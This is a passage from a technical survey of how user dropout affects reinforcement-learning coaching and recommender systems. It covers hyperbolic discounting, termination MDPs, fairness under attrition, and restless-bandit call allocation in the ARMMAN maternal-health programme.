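Multiplying the gamma density by exp(−λt) gives a function of the same form with β + t in place of β, so the integral is a ratio of two known constants. The hazards of people still active at time t therefore also follow a gamma distribution, with mean α/(β + t). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives both results. The mean is the pooled hazard, and it falls towards zero as t grows even though each person's hazard stays constant.

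When α is 1, the curve becomes 1/(1 + kt) with k = 1/β, the standard form of hyperbolic discounting. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used uncertainty about a hazard to explain why experimental subjects discount short delays more steeply than long ones. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, illustrate the pattern with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million now, but would choose the $1.1 million if the same offer were for day 365 or day 366. A promise that has survived for a year is probably not very risky. The same mathematics describes both a single unknown hazard and a population whose hazards vary.

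If every active week yields one unit, the hyperbolic curve gives an expected total of β/(α − 1) in continuous time when α is above 1. When α is 1 or less, the total is infinite, as a theorem by Schultheis and colleagues implies. This can happen with ordinary-looking data. A gamma distribution with α at about 0.68 and β at about 5.6 matches the running example's pooled hazard rate at the start and after ten weeks, but its expected total is infinite, while the true average is 27.5 units. Under this distribution, some users have hazards very close to zero, and ten weeks of data provide little evidence about them. A designer who fits such a curve should set a programme end date or a minimum hazard.

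A falling hazard also makes value depend on time. Someone active at time t will still be active at a later time τ with probability S(τ)/S(t), so the best action for the same state can differ between week 2 and week 30. Schultheis and colleagues solve for a value function that includes elapsed time. Fedus and colleagues learn several value functions, each with its own constant discount factor, and combine them with fixed weights. For any given policy, the running example needs only two value functions, with discount factors of 0.98 and 0.80. Equal weights are correct in week 1, but by week 11 the weights should be 88% for the 0.98 function and 12% for the other. A coach that kept the weights fixed would treat someone who had been active for six months like a new user. Schultheis and colleagues criticise the fixed-weight method because its value function and policy don't change over time.

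### Random programme lengths

The discount function does not need to come from a gamma distribution or any other formula. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, consider an episode whose length H comes from an arbitrary distribution. For a coach, an episode is one user's time in the programme. They show that

E[R₁ + … + R_H] = Σₜ P(H ≥ t) E[Rₜ]

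The weight on week t is the survival probability P(H ≥ t), whatever the shape of the survival curve. The discount factor between week t and the next is P(H ≥ t + 1)/P(H ≥ t), or 1 − hₜ, where hₜ is the dropout hazard. In the mixed population, this factor rises from 0.89 in week 1 to 0.96 in week 11 and 0.98 in week 26.

Mandal and colleagues require the average episode length to be finite, which rules out a survival curve of 1/(1 + t). Their algorithm picks a cut-off beyond which the remaining weights are small, then works backwards from it, computing a separate table of action values for each step. To lose no more than 1% of the total weight, the cut-off must be at least 21 weeks for the likely leaver and 228 for the likely stayer. Mandal and colleagues warn against using the average length as a fixed horizon when some episodes are very long. In the mixed population, the average is 27.5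 weeks, but more than half of the expected total comes after week 27.

They also state that regret, an algorithm's shortfall against a benchmark policy, is never larger with random episode lengths than under the matching discount. Under their definition it can be larger, because the benchmark for random lengths knows each episode's length in advance. A coach with that knowledge could give quick wins to people about to leave and slower training to everyone else, and so outperform any coach without it. This does not affect the equality of expected rewards.

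The lengths in this model do not depend on the policy, so the model covers dropout hazards that change from week to week, but not messages that cause people to drop out.

### The Termination MDP

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model departures that an agent provokes. Their Termination Markov Decision Process, or Termination MDP, includes an observer who can end the interaction, such as a passenger who takes over from a self-driving car or a user who abandons a recommender. Each action in each state has a cost to the observer, which the agent can't see. The costs add up to C, and the probability of termination at each step is

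ρ(C − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The bias b is the observer's initial tolerance. Costs may be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes. The reward is zero after termination.

Termination depends on the whole history, but the agent doesn't need to remember all of it. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the current state and the accumulated cost are enough to choose the best action. The value then satisfies

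Q(s, a, C) = E[R + (1 − ρ(C − b))Q(s′, a′, C + c(s′, a′))]

where C includes the cost of the current action and c is the cost of the next one. This is the general Bellman equation with an estimated hazard, and the dynamic discount is γ = 1 − ρ(C − b). In the experiments b was 6. At zero cost, the discount is therefore 0.9975 and the horizon about 400 steps if no further costs arise. At a cost of 3, the discount is 0.95 and the horizon 21 steps, and at a cost of 6 they are 0.5 and two steps. Tennenholtz and colleagues remark that zero cost gives γ = ρ(−b), but this looks like a slip. By their own equation it gives 1 − ρ(−b), which equals ρ(b). With b at 6, the formula in the remark would give a discount of 0.0025, and the agent would almost ignore the next step.

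The agent learns the costs from terminations the way a hazard model learns from user-weeks. Each step the observer allows to continue is a negative example, and each termination is a positive one. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated cost shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Learning is hardest when termination is nearly certain or very unlikely. An extra cost of 0.1 raises a 20% hazard by about 1.6 percentage points, but a 2% hazard by only 0.2. A coach will therefore take much longer to learn which actions annoy a user who is unlikely to quit.

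For larger problems, they train three neural networks to estimate the costs, each on a different random resample of the data. The networks use only a limited window of history, which assumes that the observer forgets older mistakes. For each action, the agent uses the lowest of the three estimates. The estimates tend to differ where data are scarce, so using the lowest makes the agent more likely to try unfamiliar behaviour. For a coach, this would mean testing potentially annoying messages on real people.

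Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method on four small arcade games and on Backseat Driver, a driving game in which the agent earns reward for overtaking other cars. In one version, collecting coins annoyed a simulated passenger. For another version, five people watched recorded driving and stopped the recording when they felt continual discomfort. A model trained on 512 of these terminations was then used to simulate the passenger. The table shows the average reward over five runs, with and without the dynamic discount.

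| Task | With | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Backseat Driver, coins | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Backseat Driver, human terminations | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Space Invaders | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Seaquest | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Breakout | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Asterix | 1.0 | 0.8 |

With human terminations, the standard deviations were 1.3 and 0.7. The difference in Asterix is small relative to the variation between runs. The agent without the dynamic discount still received the estimated cost as part of its state, and its episodes still ended at termination, so the improvement probably reflects better value estimates rather than a different goal. The evidence for using the lowest cost estimate is weaker, since averaging the three networks' estimates scored 8.8 with human terminations. Training took 67% longer than with a standard method that ignored termination.

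These 2022 results come from simple games, and a coach would need a different model of forgetting. The follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023), models past effects as fading gradually. At each step, the model multiplies the accumulated effect by a factor α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the gamma distribution's shape), then adds the latest effect. The paper describes a recommender whose questions raise or lower a user's engagement, which affects whether the user answers the next question. It tests the algorithm on a task built from film ratings.

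*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) instead keeps the agent fixed, lets a person take over for a set number of steps, and aims to help that person decide when to intervene. AI-Tutor is closer to a coach because its continuation probability depends on the learner's state and the next recommendation.

The fading effect in the 2023 model has the same form as the HeartSteps dosage. A designer could add the dosage as a feature in a hazard model to test whether accumulated messages make people drop out as well as lowering their step counts.

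## How maximising total outcome changes the coaching likely leavers get

Under the total-outcome objective, the likely stayer is worth 50 units and the likely leaver 5. This gap alone gives the coach no reason to neglect the likely leaver. Dropout affects the choice of coaching only when the available actions produce benefits at different times or change how long the user stays.

### When a lower value changes nothing

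A coach that serves one user at a time compares the actions available for that user. Suppose one message adds 0.5 units to this week's outcome, another adds 1, and neither affects any later week. The likely leaver's expected total is 5.5 with the first message and 6 with the second, and the likely stayer's is 50.5 with the first and 51 with the second. The coach sends both users the second message, because their other weeks are worth the same whichever message it sends. One user's value affects another's coaching only when the two users compete for the same coaching time.

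The discount factor can be irrelevant even when an action might drive the user away. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) considers a platform that decides how intensely to contact a user, such as how many newsletters to send. More contact brings more reward, but the user leaves for good once it exceeds a tolerance that the platform can't see. Let r(x) be the reward from intensity x and F(x) the probability that a user's tolerance is below x. If each user's tolerance is fixed, the best policy uses the same intensity at every step, the one that maximises r(x)(1 − F(x)). A user who accepts an intensity once will always accept it, so changing the discount factor multiplies the value of every intensity by the same amount and leaves the best choice unchanged.

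This changes if tolerance varies from one step to the next. Each contact then carries a new risk, and the best constant intensity maximises

r(x)(1 − F(x)) / (1 − γ(1 − F(x)))

Suppose the reward equals the intensity, and tolerance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Users may also leave for unrelated reasons, at the hazards in the running example, so 1 − h replaces γ. With a fixed tolerance, the best intensity is 0.5 for both users. With a new tolerance each week, it is 0.12 for the likely stayer and 0.31 for the likely leaver. The coach contacts the likely leaver more intensely because losing that user forfeits less future reward.

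### A quick prompt or lasting motivation

A choice between immediate and delayed benefits separates the two users even when coaching has no effect on dropout. Suppose the coach has one session to fill this week. A quick prompt adds 1 unit to this week's outcome. A motivation-building session, such as a conversation about which activities the user enjoys, adds nothing this week but 0.15 units in every later week the user is active. The expected number of later active weeks is (1 − h)/h, so building is worth

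0.15 × (1 − h)/h

| | Likely stayer | Likely leaver | Unknown, equally likely to be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected later active weeks | 49 | 4 | 26.5 |
| Value of a quick prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of motivation-building | 7.35 | 0.60 | 3.98 |

Building motivation is the better choice only if the dropout hazard is below 0.15/1.15, or about 13%. The policy therefore builds motivation for the likely stayer and sends the likely leaver a prompt. If the hazards stay constant and the gains from repeated sessions add up, the comparison is the same every week, so a likely leaver who is still active in week 20 will have received 20 prompts and no motivation-building.

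An explicit discount factor makes building motivation less attractive for every user. The coach builds motivation only if the effective discount factor, γ(1 − h), is above 0.87. With a weekly γ of 0.88, it would send prompts to both users, so the likely stayer would lose the more valuable coaching, which builds motivation. A coach with HeartSteps' two-day horizon would never build motivation for anyone.

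A coach that can't tell the users apart builds for both, because building gains 3.98 units on average, well above the 1 unit from the prompt. The users are therefore treated differently only when the coach predicts individual risk. By the measured outcome, this prediction helps the likely leaver, who gains 1 unit from the prompt instead of 0.60 from building. Across 50 users of each kind, it raises the total gain from about 398 units to 418.

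Treating a likely stayer as a likely leaver loses 6.35 units, while the opposite mistake loses only 0.40. A coach that maximises total outcome therefore switches to prompts only when the probability that someone is a likely leaver exceeds 94%.

A coach that averages the hazards before calculating the horizon will switch to prompts much too early. If someone has a 70% chance of being a likely leaver, the average hazard is 14.6%. That is above the 13% threshold, so the coach sends a prompt, even though building motivation is worth 2.6 units on average for such a person. The coach makes this error once the probability passes 61%, and so withholds motivation-building from people who may well be likely stayers.

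### Evidence that motivation may come first

The example assumes that coaching can produce benefits that appear later. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides tentative evidence for this from a four-week study of an iPhone app, also called Bloom, that helps people plan and track exercise with a chatbot coach built on a large language model. In the study, 26 people used the full app and 28 used a version without the language model. Both groups became more active. On average, participants took 1,680 more steps a day than before the study, and the share who met the guideline of 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 36% to 72%.

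The chatbot had no clear advantage in activity, but it seemed to affect attitudes. Participants' agreement that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale with the chatbot, compared with 0.8 without it. In interviews, people who used the chatbot also said they were kinder to themselves about missed sessions and had a broader idea of what counts as exercise. Jörke and colleagues suggest that such changes may precede lasting changes in behaviour. If so, a coach rewarded only for steps over a few weeks would receive little reward for these conversations.

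The step counts show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weak. The chatbot group increased its steps by 692 a day less than the other group, but the gap shifted in the chatbot's favour by 229 steps a day each week. At that rate, a deficit of 692 would disappear in about three weeks, when almost half of the likely leavers would have left. Neither estimate was statistically significant, and Jörke and colleagues did not test the survey differences for significance. They call for a study of several months to a year with hundreds of participants.

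The study also says little about dropout. Participants received between $126 and $250, and only two of the 56 who enrolled dropped out.

### A short course for a short stay

Likely leavers can benefit from different coaching. For example, someone training for a charity walk three weeks away may plan to delete the app afterwards. Help with this week's training is probably more useful to them than a conversation about lifelong habits. If the coach correctly estimates how long they will stay, its short horizon matches what they want from the programme.

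Even with accurate hazards, the choice will turn out to be wrong for some people. In the example, building beats a prompt for anyone who stays active for at least eight weeks. About 21% of likely leavers stay that long, while 13% of likely stayers leave sooner. The coach can't identify these people in advance from the hazards alone, so a prompt that looks wrong in hindsight may still have been the best choice.

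This defence has limits. The value of 0.60 leaves out any benefit after the user stops using the app, although their motivation may last longer. The calculation also treats the 20% hazard as something coaching can't change.

### When the coach causes the departure it predicts

Suppose motivation-building also halves the likely leaver's hazard, from 20% to 10%, starting next week. The expected totals, including the usual 1 unit a week, are then

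prompt: 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6

building: 1 + 0.8 × 1.15 × 10 = 10.2

building, if the model assumes a fixed hazard: 1 + 0.8 × 1.15 × 5 = 5.6

The model with a fixed hazard chooses the prompt, although building would produce 70% more. An accurate model that also maximised total outcome would choose building, so the objective doesn't cause this mistake.

Building beats the prompt even with a much smaller reduction in dropout than this, as long as it lowers the later hazard from 20% to below 18.4%. A designer could easily miss such a small effect, because detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 9,500 user-weeks with building and as many without.

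The hazard model needs both this week's action and a state that records past motivation-building, much as the HeartSteps dosage records past messages. In the example, the user's chance of leaving this week is 20% whether the coach prompts or builds, so the action alone would correctly show no immediate effect. With a record of past sessions, the model can also learn that people who have had them leave less often in later weeks.

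Without this information, the mistake can perpetuate itself. The model predicts that certain users will leave soon, so the coach sends them prompts. They then leave at the predicted rate of 20% a week, so a calibration test finds no error. Retraining adds more records of similar users who received prompts and left, but none that show what would have happened with motivation-building.

The same process can turn a small difference between users into a large one. Suppose two users have hazards of 12% and 14%, and building would halve either hazard from the following week. A model that assumes fixed hazards has a threshold of 13%, so it builds for the first user and prompts the second. The first user then stays for 15.7 weeks on average, and the second for 7.1. In the records, the first user would seem much more committed from the start.

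Randomising coaching, as HeartSteps already does, can expose the mistake. Suppose a programme has 1,000 likely leavers and gives a random 100 of them motivation-building in the first week. If motivation-building halves the later dropout hazard, about 58% of them will still be active in week 5, compared with 41% of the rest. If it has no effect on dropout, the experiment loses only about 40 of an expected 6,000 units.

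It is unclear how much motivation-building affects dropout in practice. In the Bloom study, fitted daily app use on day 28 was 146 seconds with the chatbot and 12 seconds without it. But conversations take time, and people who spend longer in an app won't necessarily keep it longer.

### Likely stayers supply most of the training data

Likely leavers can also receive worse coaching because likely stayers supply about 91% of the recorded weeks, even when equal numbers of each start. Suppose a morning message raises a likely stayer's weekly outcome by 0.3 units and lowers a likely leaver's by the same amount. A model that estimates one effect for everyone will put it at about +0.25, so the coach will send the message to both. Giving each user equal weight would produce an estimate of zero. The problem doesn't come from planning ahead, so a contextual bandit would make the same mistake. Estimating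 the effects separately removes the bias, but the likely leavers' estimate would have a standard error about three times that of the likely stayers', because it uses a tenth as much data.

If unsuitable coaching also makes people leave, the imbalance can grow. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, model the number of active users in a group as

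N(t + 1) = N(t) × π + β

where π is the share who stay from one step to the next and β is the number of newcomers. At each step, the system chooses the decisions that minimise average loss, a measure of how badly it serves its current users. A larger group counts for more in this average. If its growing share leads to decisions that keep more of its members and fewer of the other group's, Zhang and colleagues prove that the imbalance continues to grow. Their proof assumes that the groups start in the same proportions as their newcomers and are initially growing. One case that meets the condition is when people are more likely to leave as their loss rises, and that loss is the quantity the system minimises.

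A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 55 people from group A and 45 from group B join a coaching programme each week. The coach uses one setting between 0 and 1 for all users. Group A does best at 1 and group B at 0, and a group's loss is the squared distance from its best setting. Each group's dropout hazard is 2% plus 20% of its loss, so the groups are equally likely to stay when the coach serves them equally well. The setting that minimises average loss equals group A's share of active users.

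| | At the start | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's share of active users | 55% | 91% |
| Group A's weekly hazard | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Group B's weekly hazard | 8.1% | 18.7% |

The long-run hazards are close to those of the likely stayer and likely leaver, but here the coaching caused almost all of the difference. A designer who saw only the later records could mistake members of group B for people who are naturally likely to leave.

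Zhang and colleagues warn that a disadvantaged group may eventually disappear from the data, but in their model newcomers always keep the group's numbers above zero. Its share can approach zero only if the other group's retention approaches 100%.

Common fairness rules may not stop this process. Zhang and colleagues find that imbalances can grow even when a system applies the same decision threshold to both groups or gives them equal rates of positive decisions. A rule helps when it equalises whatever makes people leave. In the example, everyone receives the same setting, yet group B leaves faster. Sending both groups the same number of messages could fail in the same way if people leave because the messages are unhelpful.

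*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) also models retention as falling with a user's loss, and shows that minimising average loss can make an initially fair model unfair. It instead proposes minimising the loss of the worst-served group, without knowing who belongs to which group. In the example, this would fix the setting at 0.5, so both hazards would be 7% and group A's share would stay at 55%.

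But the programme would have only about 1,430 active users in the long run, compared with 2,800 when the coach minimises average loss. If each active week produced the same outcome, maximising total outcome would mean choosing the unequal programme, in which the average member of group B stays for 5.3 weeks instead of 14.3.

### When the risk of losing users improves their treatment

The possibility of permanent departure can also encourage better treatment. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies an app whose most profitable content may make users less satisfied. An active user continues with probability f, which rises with satisfaction. An absent user returns at each step with probability (1 − c)f, where c is called friction. Nobody returns if c is 1, while at 0 an absent user is as likely to use the app at the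 next step as an active one.

Calvano and colleagues prove that absences are equivalent to a discount that varies with satisfaction. In the two extreme cases, the discount between one use of the app and the next is

nobody returns: γf

users return freely: γf/(1 − γ + γf)

The first expression is the effective discount factor, since f = 1 − h. The second is larger whenever γ and f are between 0 and 1, because a lost user may come back.

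In one of their examples, γ is 0.9 and a moderately satisfied user continues with probability 0.60. A very satisfied user continues with probability 0.99. A dissatisfied user stops for good. Suppose ordinary content earns 1 unit per use, and raising a user from moderate to high satisfaction costs 3.6 units once. The app could also earn an extra 3.6 units immediately by showing content that drives the user away. The expected discounted revenue is then

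| Strategy | Users return freely | Nobody returns |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the user moderately satisfied | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Invest in high satisfaction | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Take the extra revenue and lose the user | 4.6 | 4.6 |

When users can return freely, the app does slightly better by leaving them moderately satisfied. If departure is permanent, the app invests in its users, who get better content, though it earns less overall.

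This incentive is strongest for users who are already likely to stay. With a weekly γ of 0.99 and free return, reducing the hazard by one percentage point is worth 0.99 units for either user in the running example. If departure is permanent, the same reduction is worth 16.7 units for the likely stayer but only 0.24 for the likely leaver. Calvano and colleagues' formula implies that making departure permanent increases the incentive to improve retention only when the hazard is below about 9%. Above that, the user's expected stay is so short that a small improvement in retention adds little reward.

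Calvano and colleagues also prove that an app should keep a user reasonably satisfied most of the time if that user's expected value is high enough. The required value is lower when satisfaction more strongly affects whether the user stays. This result may not protect likely leavers, whose expected value is low. For users with extremely high or low satisfaction, the app loses almost nothing by showing its most profitable content next, because one more experience hardly changes their chance of staying.

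These results are theoretical and concern an app that earns revenue at its users' expense. A coach rewarded for users' progress has less reason to exploit them, but the same conflict could arise if the reward includes steps but not how tiresome users find the messages.

### Recommenders that serve several types of user

When a recommender doesn't know a user's type, maximising the total outcome can favour the type that stays longer. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two types of user, X and Y, who leave the first time they don't click on a recommendation.

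| | Type X (40% of users) | Type Y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clicking on category 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Chance of clicking on category 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The best policy recommends category 2 until the seventh recommendation, then switches permanently to category 1. A user who remains at that point has only a 44% chance of being type X, so the policy switches to a category that probably doesn't suit them. The switch is still worthwhile because a type X user clicks 0.33 more times on average under category 1, while a type Y user clicks 0.25 fewer times. Fewer than four users in 1,000 reach the seventh recommendation, so always recommending category 2 would lose only about 0.00001 clicks per user.

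The conflict is much larger in the Keinan and Ben-Porat example where the best policy leaves half of the users with almost nothing. In a later version of that work, *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) prove that for a broad class of problems the best policy eventually settles on a single category. They also point out that a dislike is informative but comes too late, because the user has already left. The recommender can therefore adapt only to people who liked what it showed them. After a user likes category A once, the probability that they belong to the group it suits rises from 50% to 90%.

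Here, identifying each user's type from the start would help the group that does poorly under the common policy. The recommender would show category A to the first group and category B to the second. The second group's average would rise from 0.11 likes to 4.26, while the first group's would remain at 19.

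## Dividing limited coaching time between likely stayers and likely leavers

An app can send one user a better message without taking anything from another, but when a human coach has time for only 20 calls a week, each call to a likely stayer is one that a likely leaver doesn't get. The gap between 50 units and 5 can then influence who gets help, but it doesn't always favour the likely stayer, because priority depends on how a call changes each user's dropout hazard.

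### What a prevented departure is worth

Suppose a call lowers a user's hazard this week from h to h′ and has no other effect. The user is then more likely to reach next week, when their expected future total is V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)). The call therefore adds

γ(h − h′)V = γ(h − h′)/(1 − γ(1 − h))

A call that rules out dropout for the week has h′ = 0. With γ at 1, its value is h × 1/h, or exactly 1 unit, for every user. The likely leaver is ten times as likely to be about to leave, but a likely stayer who remains produces ten times as much afterwards, so the two effects cancel. Other kinds of help give different priorities.

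| Effect of the help | Stayer, γ = 1 | Leaver, γ = 1 | Stayer, γ = 0.95 | Leaver, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout this week | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Hazard halved this week | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Hazard one percentage point lower this week | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Hazard halved permanently | 50 | 5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Hazard lowered permanently to 2% | 0 | 45 | 0 | 10.3 |

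With γ at 1, the value of help that lasts one week equals the fraction by which it cuts that week's dropout hazard. A cut of one percentage point removes half of the likely stayer's 2% hazard but only a twentieth of the likely leaver's 20%. Halving the hazard permanently doubles the expected stay, which adds 50 weeks for the likely stayer and 5 for the likely leaver. Turning a likely leaver into a likely stayer adds 45 weeks.

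An explicit discount factor shifts priority towards the likely leaver because it reduces the value of the likely stayer's longer future more. At a weekly γ of 0.95, removing the risk of dropout for one week is worth almost three times as much for the likely leaver as for the likely stayer. Permanently halving the hazard is also worth more for the likely leaver when γ is below about 0.957.

The form of the hazard model can determine who gets priority before anyone looks at the data. In a logistic regression with a single weight of −0.3 on receiving a call, the call lowers a 2% hazard to 1.5% and a 20% hazard to 15.6%. With γ at 1, the call is worth 0.26 units for the likely stayer and 0.22 for the likely leaver. The two values are close because the model applies the same odds multiplier to everyone.

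### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

A programme with thousands of users must choose each week which ones to call. Mathematicians call this a restless bandit problem. Each user is an "arm" with a state that may change whether or not the coach helps, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem an arm that nobody chooses stays as it was. The coach can help at most K users a week and wants to maximise the expected total reward from all users.

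Finding the best plan exactly is usually impractical, because the right choice for one user depends on the states of all the others. With 7,668 users and two states each, there are 2 to the power 7,668 combinations. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, use a shortcut that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. It considers each user separately and adds an imaginary payment, λ, for every week in which the coach leaves that user alone. The Whittle index of state s is the smallest payment at which leaving the user alone is as good as calling:

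W(s) = min{λ : Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)}

where both values include the payments. The coach then calls the K users with the highest indices. The index is in effect the most the coach should be willing to pay for the chance to call this user now.

The method requires indexability, which means that if leaving a user alone is best at some reward for doing so, it is also best at any higher reward. Even when this condition holds, the index is a heuristic, though in some families of problems it approaches the best possible policy as the number of users grows.

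In the running example, the Whittle index for one-week help is the value already calculated, γ(h − h′)/(1 − γ(1 − h)). The coach never calls someone who has left, so that user's arm continues to earn the payment for not calling. Payments from next week onwards are therefore the same whether the user stays or leaves, and they cancel out. This leaves the coach indifferent when this week's payment equals the outcome that the call would add. The result for γ = 1 holds as a limit because the payments never end. An index policy with γ close to 1 ranks users by the proportion by which a call cuts their hazard. The permanent effects in the table are also Whittle indices if one call is enough to produce them.

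### The ARMMAN field study

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs mMitra, a service that phones expectant and new mothers with recorded health advice every week until a year after the birth. About 22% of the women drop out within three months, according to Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*. This is a weekly hazard of about 1.9%, close to the likely stayer's. Others remain enrolled but stop listening. Health workers can phone these women to encourage them, but there are far too many to call them all.

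Mate and colleagues model weekly listening rather than permanent departure. The reward is 1 for each week a woman is "engaging", meaning she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. She can stop listening and start again, so the value of a call depends on what she would do without it.

Suppose a woman who engages this week has a 90% chance of engaging next week if nobody calls. If a woman who doesn't engage has only a 10% chance of returning on her own, the advantage of engaging now is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 each week. Without discounting, it totals 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 engaging weeks. If she has a 60% chance of returning, the total is only 1.4 weeks. A call that raises the chance of engaging next week by 20 percentage points thus adds 1 week for a woman who rarely returns, while one that raises it by 30 points adds 0.43 weeks for a woman who usually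 returns. A coach that looks only one week ahead would call the woman who usually returns. In simulations with a similar mix of users, Mate and colleagues found that such a coach did worse than one that called people at random, while the Whittle index did well throughout.

Few women in the historical data had received calls, so the researchers could not estimate the effect of a call for each woman. They grouped 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters according to how their listening changed without calls. A separate model assigned new participants to clusters from registration details such as age, education, income and who in the family owned the phone. Everyone in a cluster has the same estimated probabilities, so the system needs only 80 indices, one for each combination of cluster and state.

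The field study randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups and followed them for seven weeks from 26 April 2021. Every woman continued to receive the recorded messages and could request a call. Health workers also called an average of 225 women a week in each of two groups, choosing them by enrolment date in one and by Whittle index in the other.

| | Standard care | Calls by enrolment date | Calls by Whittle index |
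|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7,667 | 7,668 | 7,668 |
| Engagement drops prevented | – | 101 | 622 |
| Reduction relative to standard care | – | 5.2% | 32.0% |
| p-value against standard care | – | 0.740 | 0.044 |

In this table, an engagement drop is a lost week of listening, not a person leaving the programme. Mate and colleagues compared each woman's state in every week with her state at the start, then added up the net losses. The total under standard care was 1,944. The roughly 1,575 calls chosen by the index saved about 0.4 engaging weeks each, compared with 0.06 for calls chosen by enrolment date.

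The index group had 28.3% fewer drops than the group called by enrolment date (p = 0.098). The evidence that it mattered which women were called is therefore weaker than the evidence that well-chosen calls are better than none.

### Whom the system selected

In the first week, the system directed every call to a woman who was not engaging, compared with 64% of the calls assigned by enrolment date. It chose women from four clusters that week and seven the next, whereas the calls assigned by enrolment date reached 20. Women in the selected clusters had a high estimated chance of engaging after a call. By week 7, 31.2% of the non-engaging women the system had selected in week 1 were listening again, compared with 13.7% of those selected by enrolment date. Some of them might have resumed without a call, so the comparison between the randomised groups is better evidence.

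The system gave priority to women who had already stopped listening, but only if it predicted that they would respond. Because registration details determine a woman's cluster, her education and income could affect whether she received a call. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), a later paper on the same programme, describes measuring both to test for fairness. ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, so nobody can test directly for differences by either.

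Someone at high risk of disengaging won't necessarily benefit much from a call. Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe an earlier pilot that began with women who a model predicted would listen little in the long term. They excluded anyone who had listened to fewer than two messages in her first 60 days, because calls to these women's numbers often reached the wrong person. They divided the remaining 6,563 women into four groups. Of the women assigned to receive calls, 37.6% went on to listen to more than half of the messages they answered, compared with 27.7% of those assigned a text message and 23.3% of those who got neither.

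Nishtala and colleagues then used these data to test whether the Whittle index would identify the women who benefit most. Among the 100 women with the highest indices, 33.8% of those in the call group listened to most messages, compared with 19.9% of those in the control group. This difference of 13.9 percentage points is no larger than the 14.3-point difference across the whole pilot. The test therefore gave no evidence that the index was better than choosing at random from the women at risk, and the evidence for it comes from the later field studies.

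Those later studies also excluded the most withdrawn women. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which only women who had answered a recorded message in the previous four weeks could receive a call. The rule avoids wasting calls on dead numbers, but women who had stopped answering got no calls, and the programme collected no evidence about whether a call could bring them back.

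### SAHELI, from listening to health

ARMMAN began using a restless-bandit system called SAHELI in April 2022, and Verma and colleagues report that it has served more than 350,000 mothers. Their account of the project from 2020 to 2025 includes a trial of two ways to train such a system.

The two-stage method trains a model to predict changes in listening as accurately as possible, then computes the Whittle indices from its predictions. Decision-focused learning uses the indices from the same kind of model to choose whom to call, estimates from past records how much listening those choices would have achieved, and adjusts the model to increase that estimate. An error in a woman's predicted behaviour then matters only if it changes who gets a call.

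Verma and colleagues randomly assigned 9,000 women to standard care or to calls planned by either decision-focused learning or a two-stage method. Each called group received 300 calls a week for six weeks. Decision-focused learning reduced engagement drops by 31% relative to standard care, and the two-stage method reduced them by 10%. A two-stage system had achieved a 32% reduction in the 2021 field study, so the benefit seems to vary considerably between groups of women or versions of the method.

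More listening is useful only if it helps mothers and babies. The trial that Dasgupta and colleagues describe enrolled 34,453 women and tested whether calls chosen by the index also changed health behaviour. The researchers ran the selection algorithm on both the intervention and control groups, but health workers called only the selected women in the intervention group. The selected women in the control group served as the comparison. Interviewers later asked women from both groups about their health, without knowing which group each woman was in. Verma and colleagues highlight three results from the 1,554 completed interviews.

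| Survey answer | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's birth weight 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

They call all three improvements significant, but the result for iron misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The survey had 23 questions, so we would expect about one to fall below that threshold by chance. Verma and colleagues interpret the birth-weight question as a test of whether mothers know the weight, but the scoring counted 2.5 or more as correct, so a higher score could also mean heavier babies.

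Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers surveyed women in the intervention group only if they had answered the health worker's call, but had no way to make the same selection in the control group. Women who answer such calls may already look after their health more actively. Dasgupta and colleagues matched the two groups by Whittle index, which balances each woman's predicted benefit but not necessarily her willingness to answer. The results are encouraging evidence of a health benefit, but they don't establish its size.

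### Programmes with an end date

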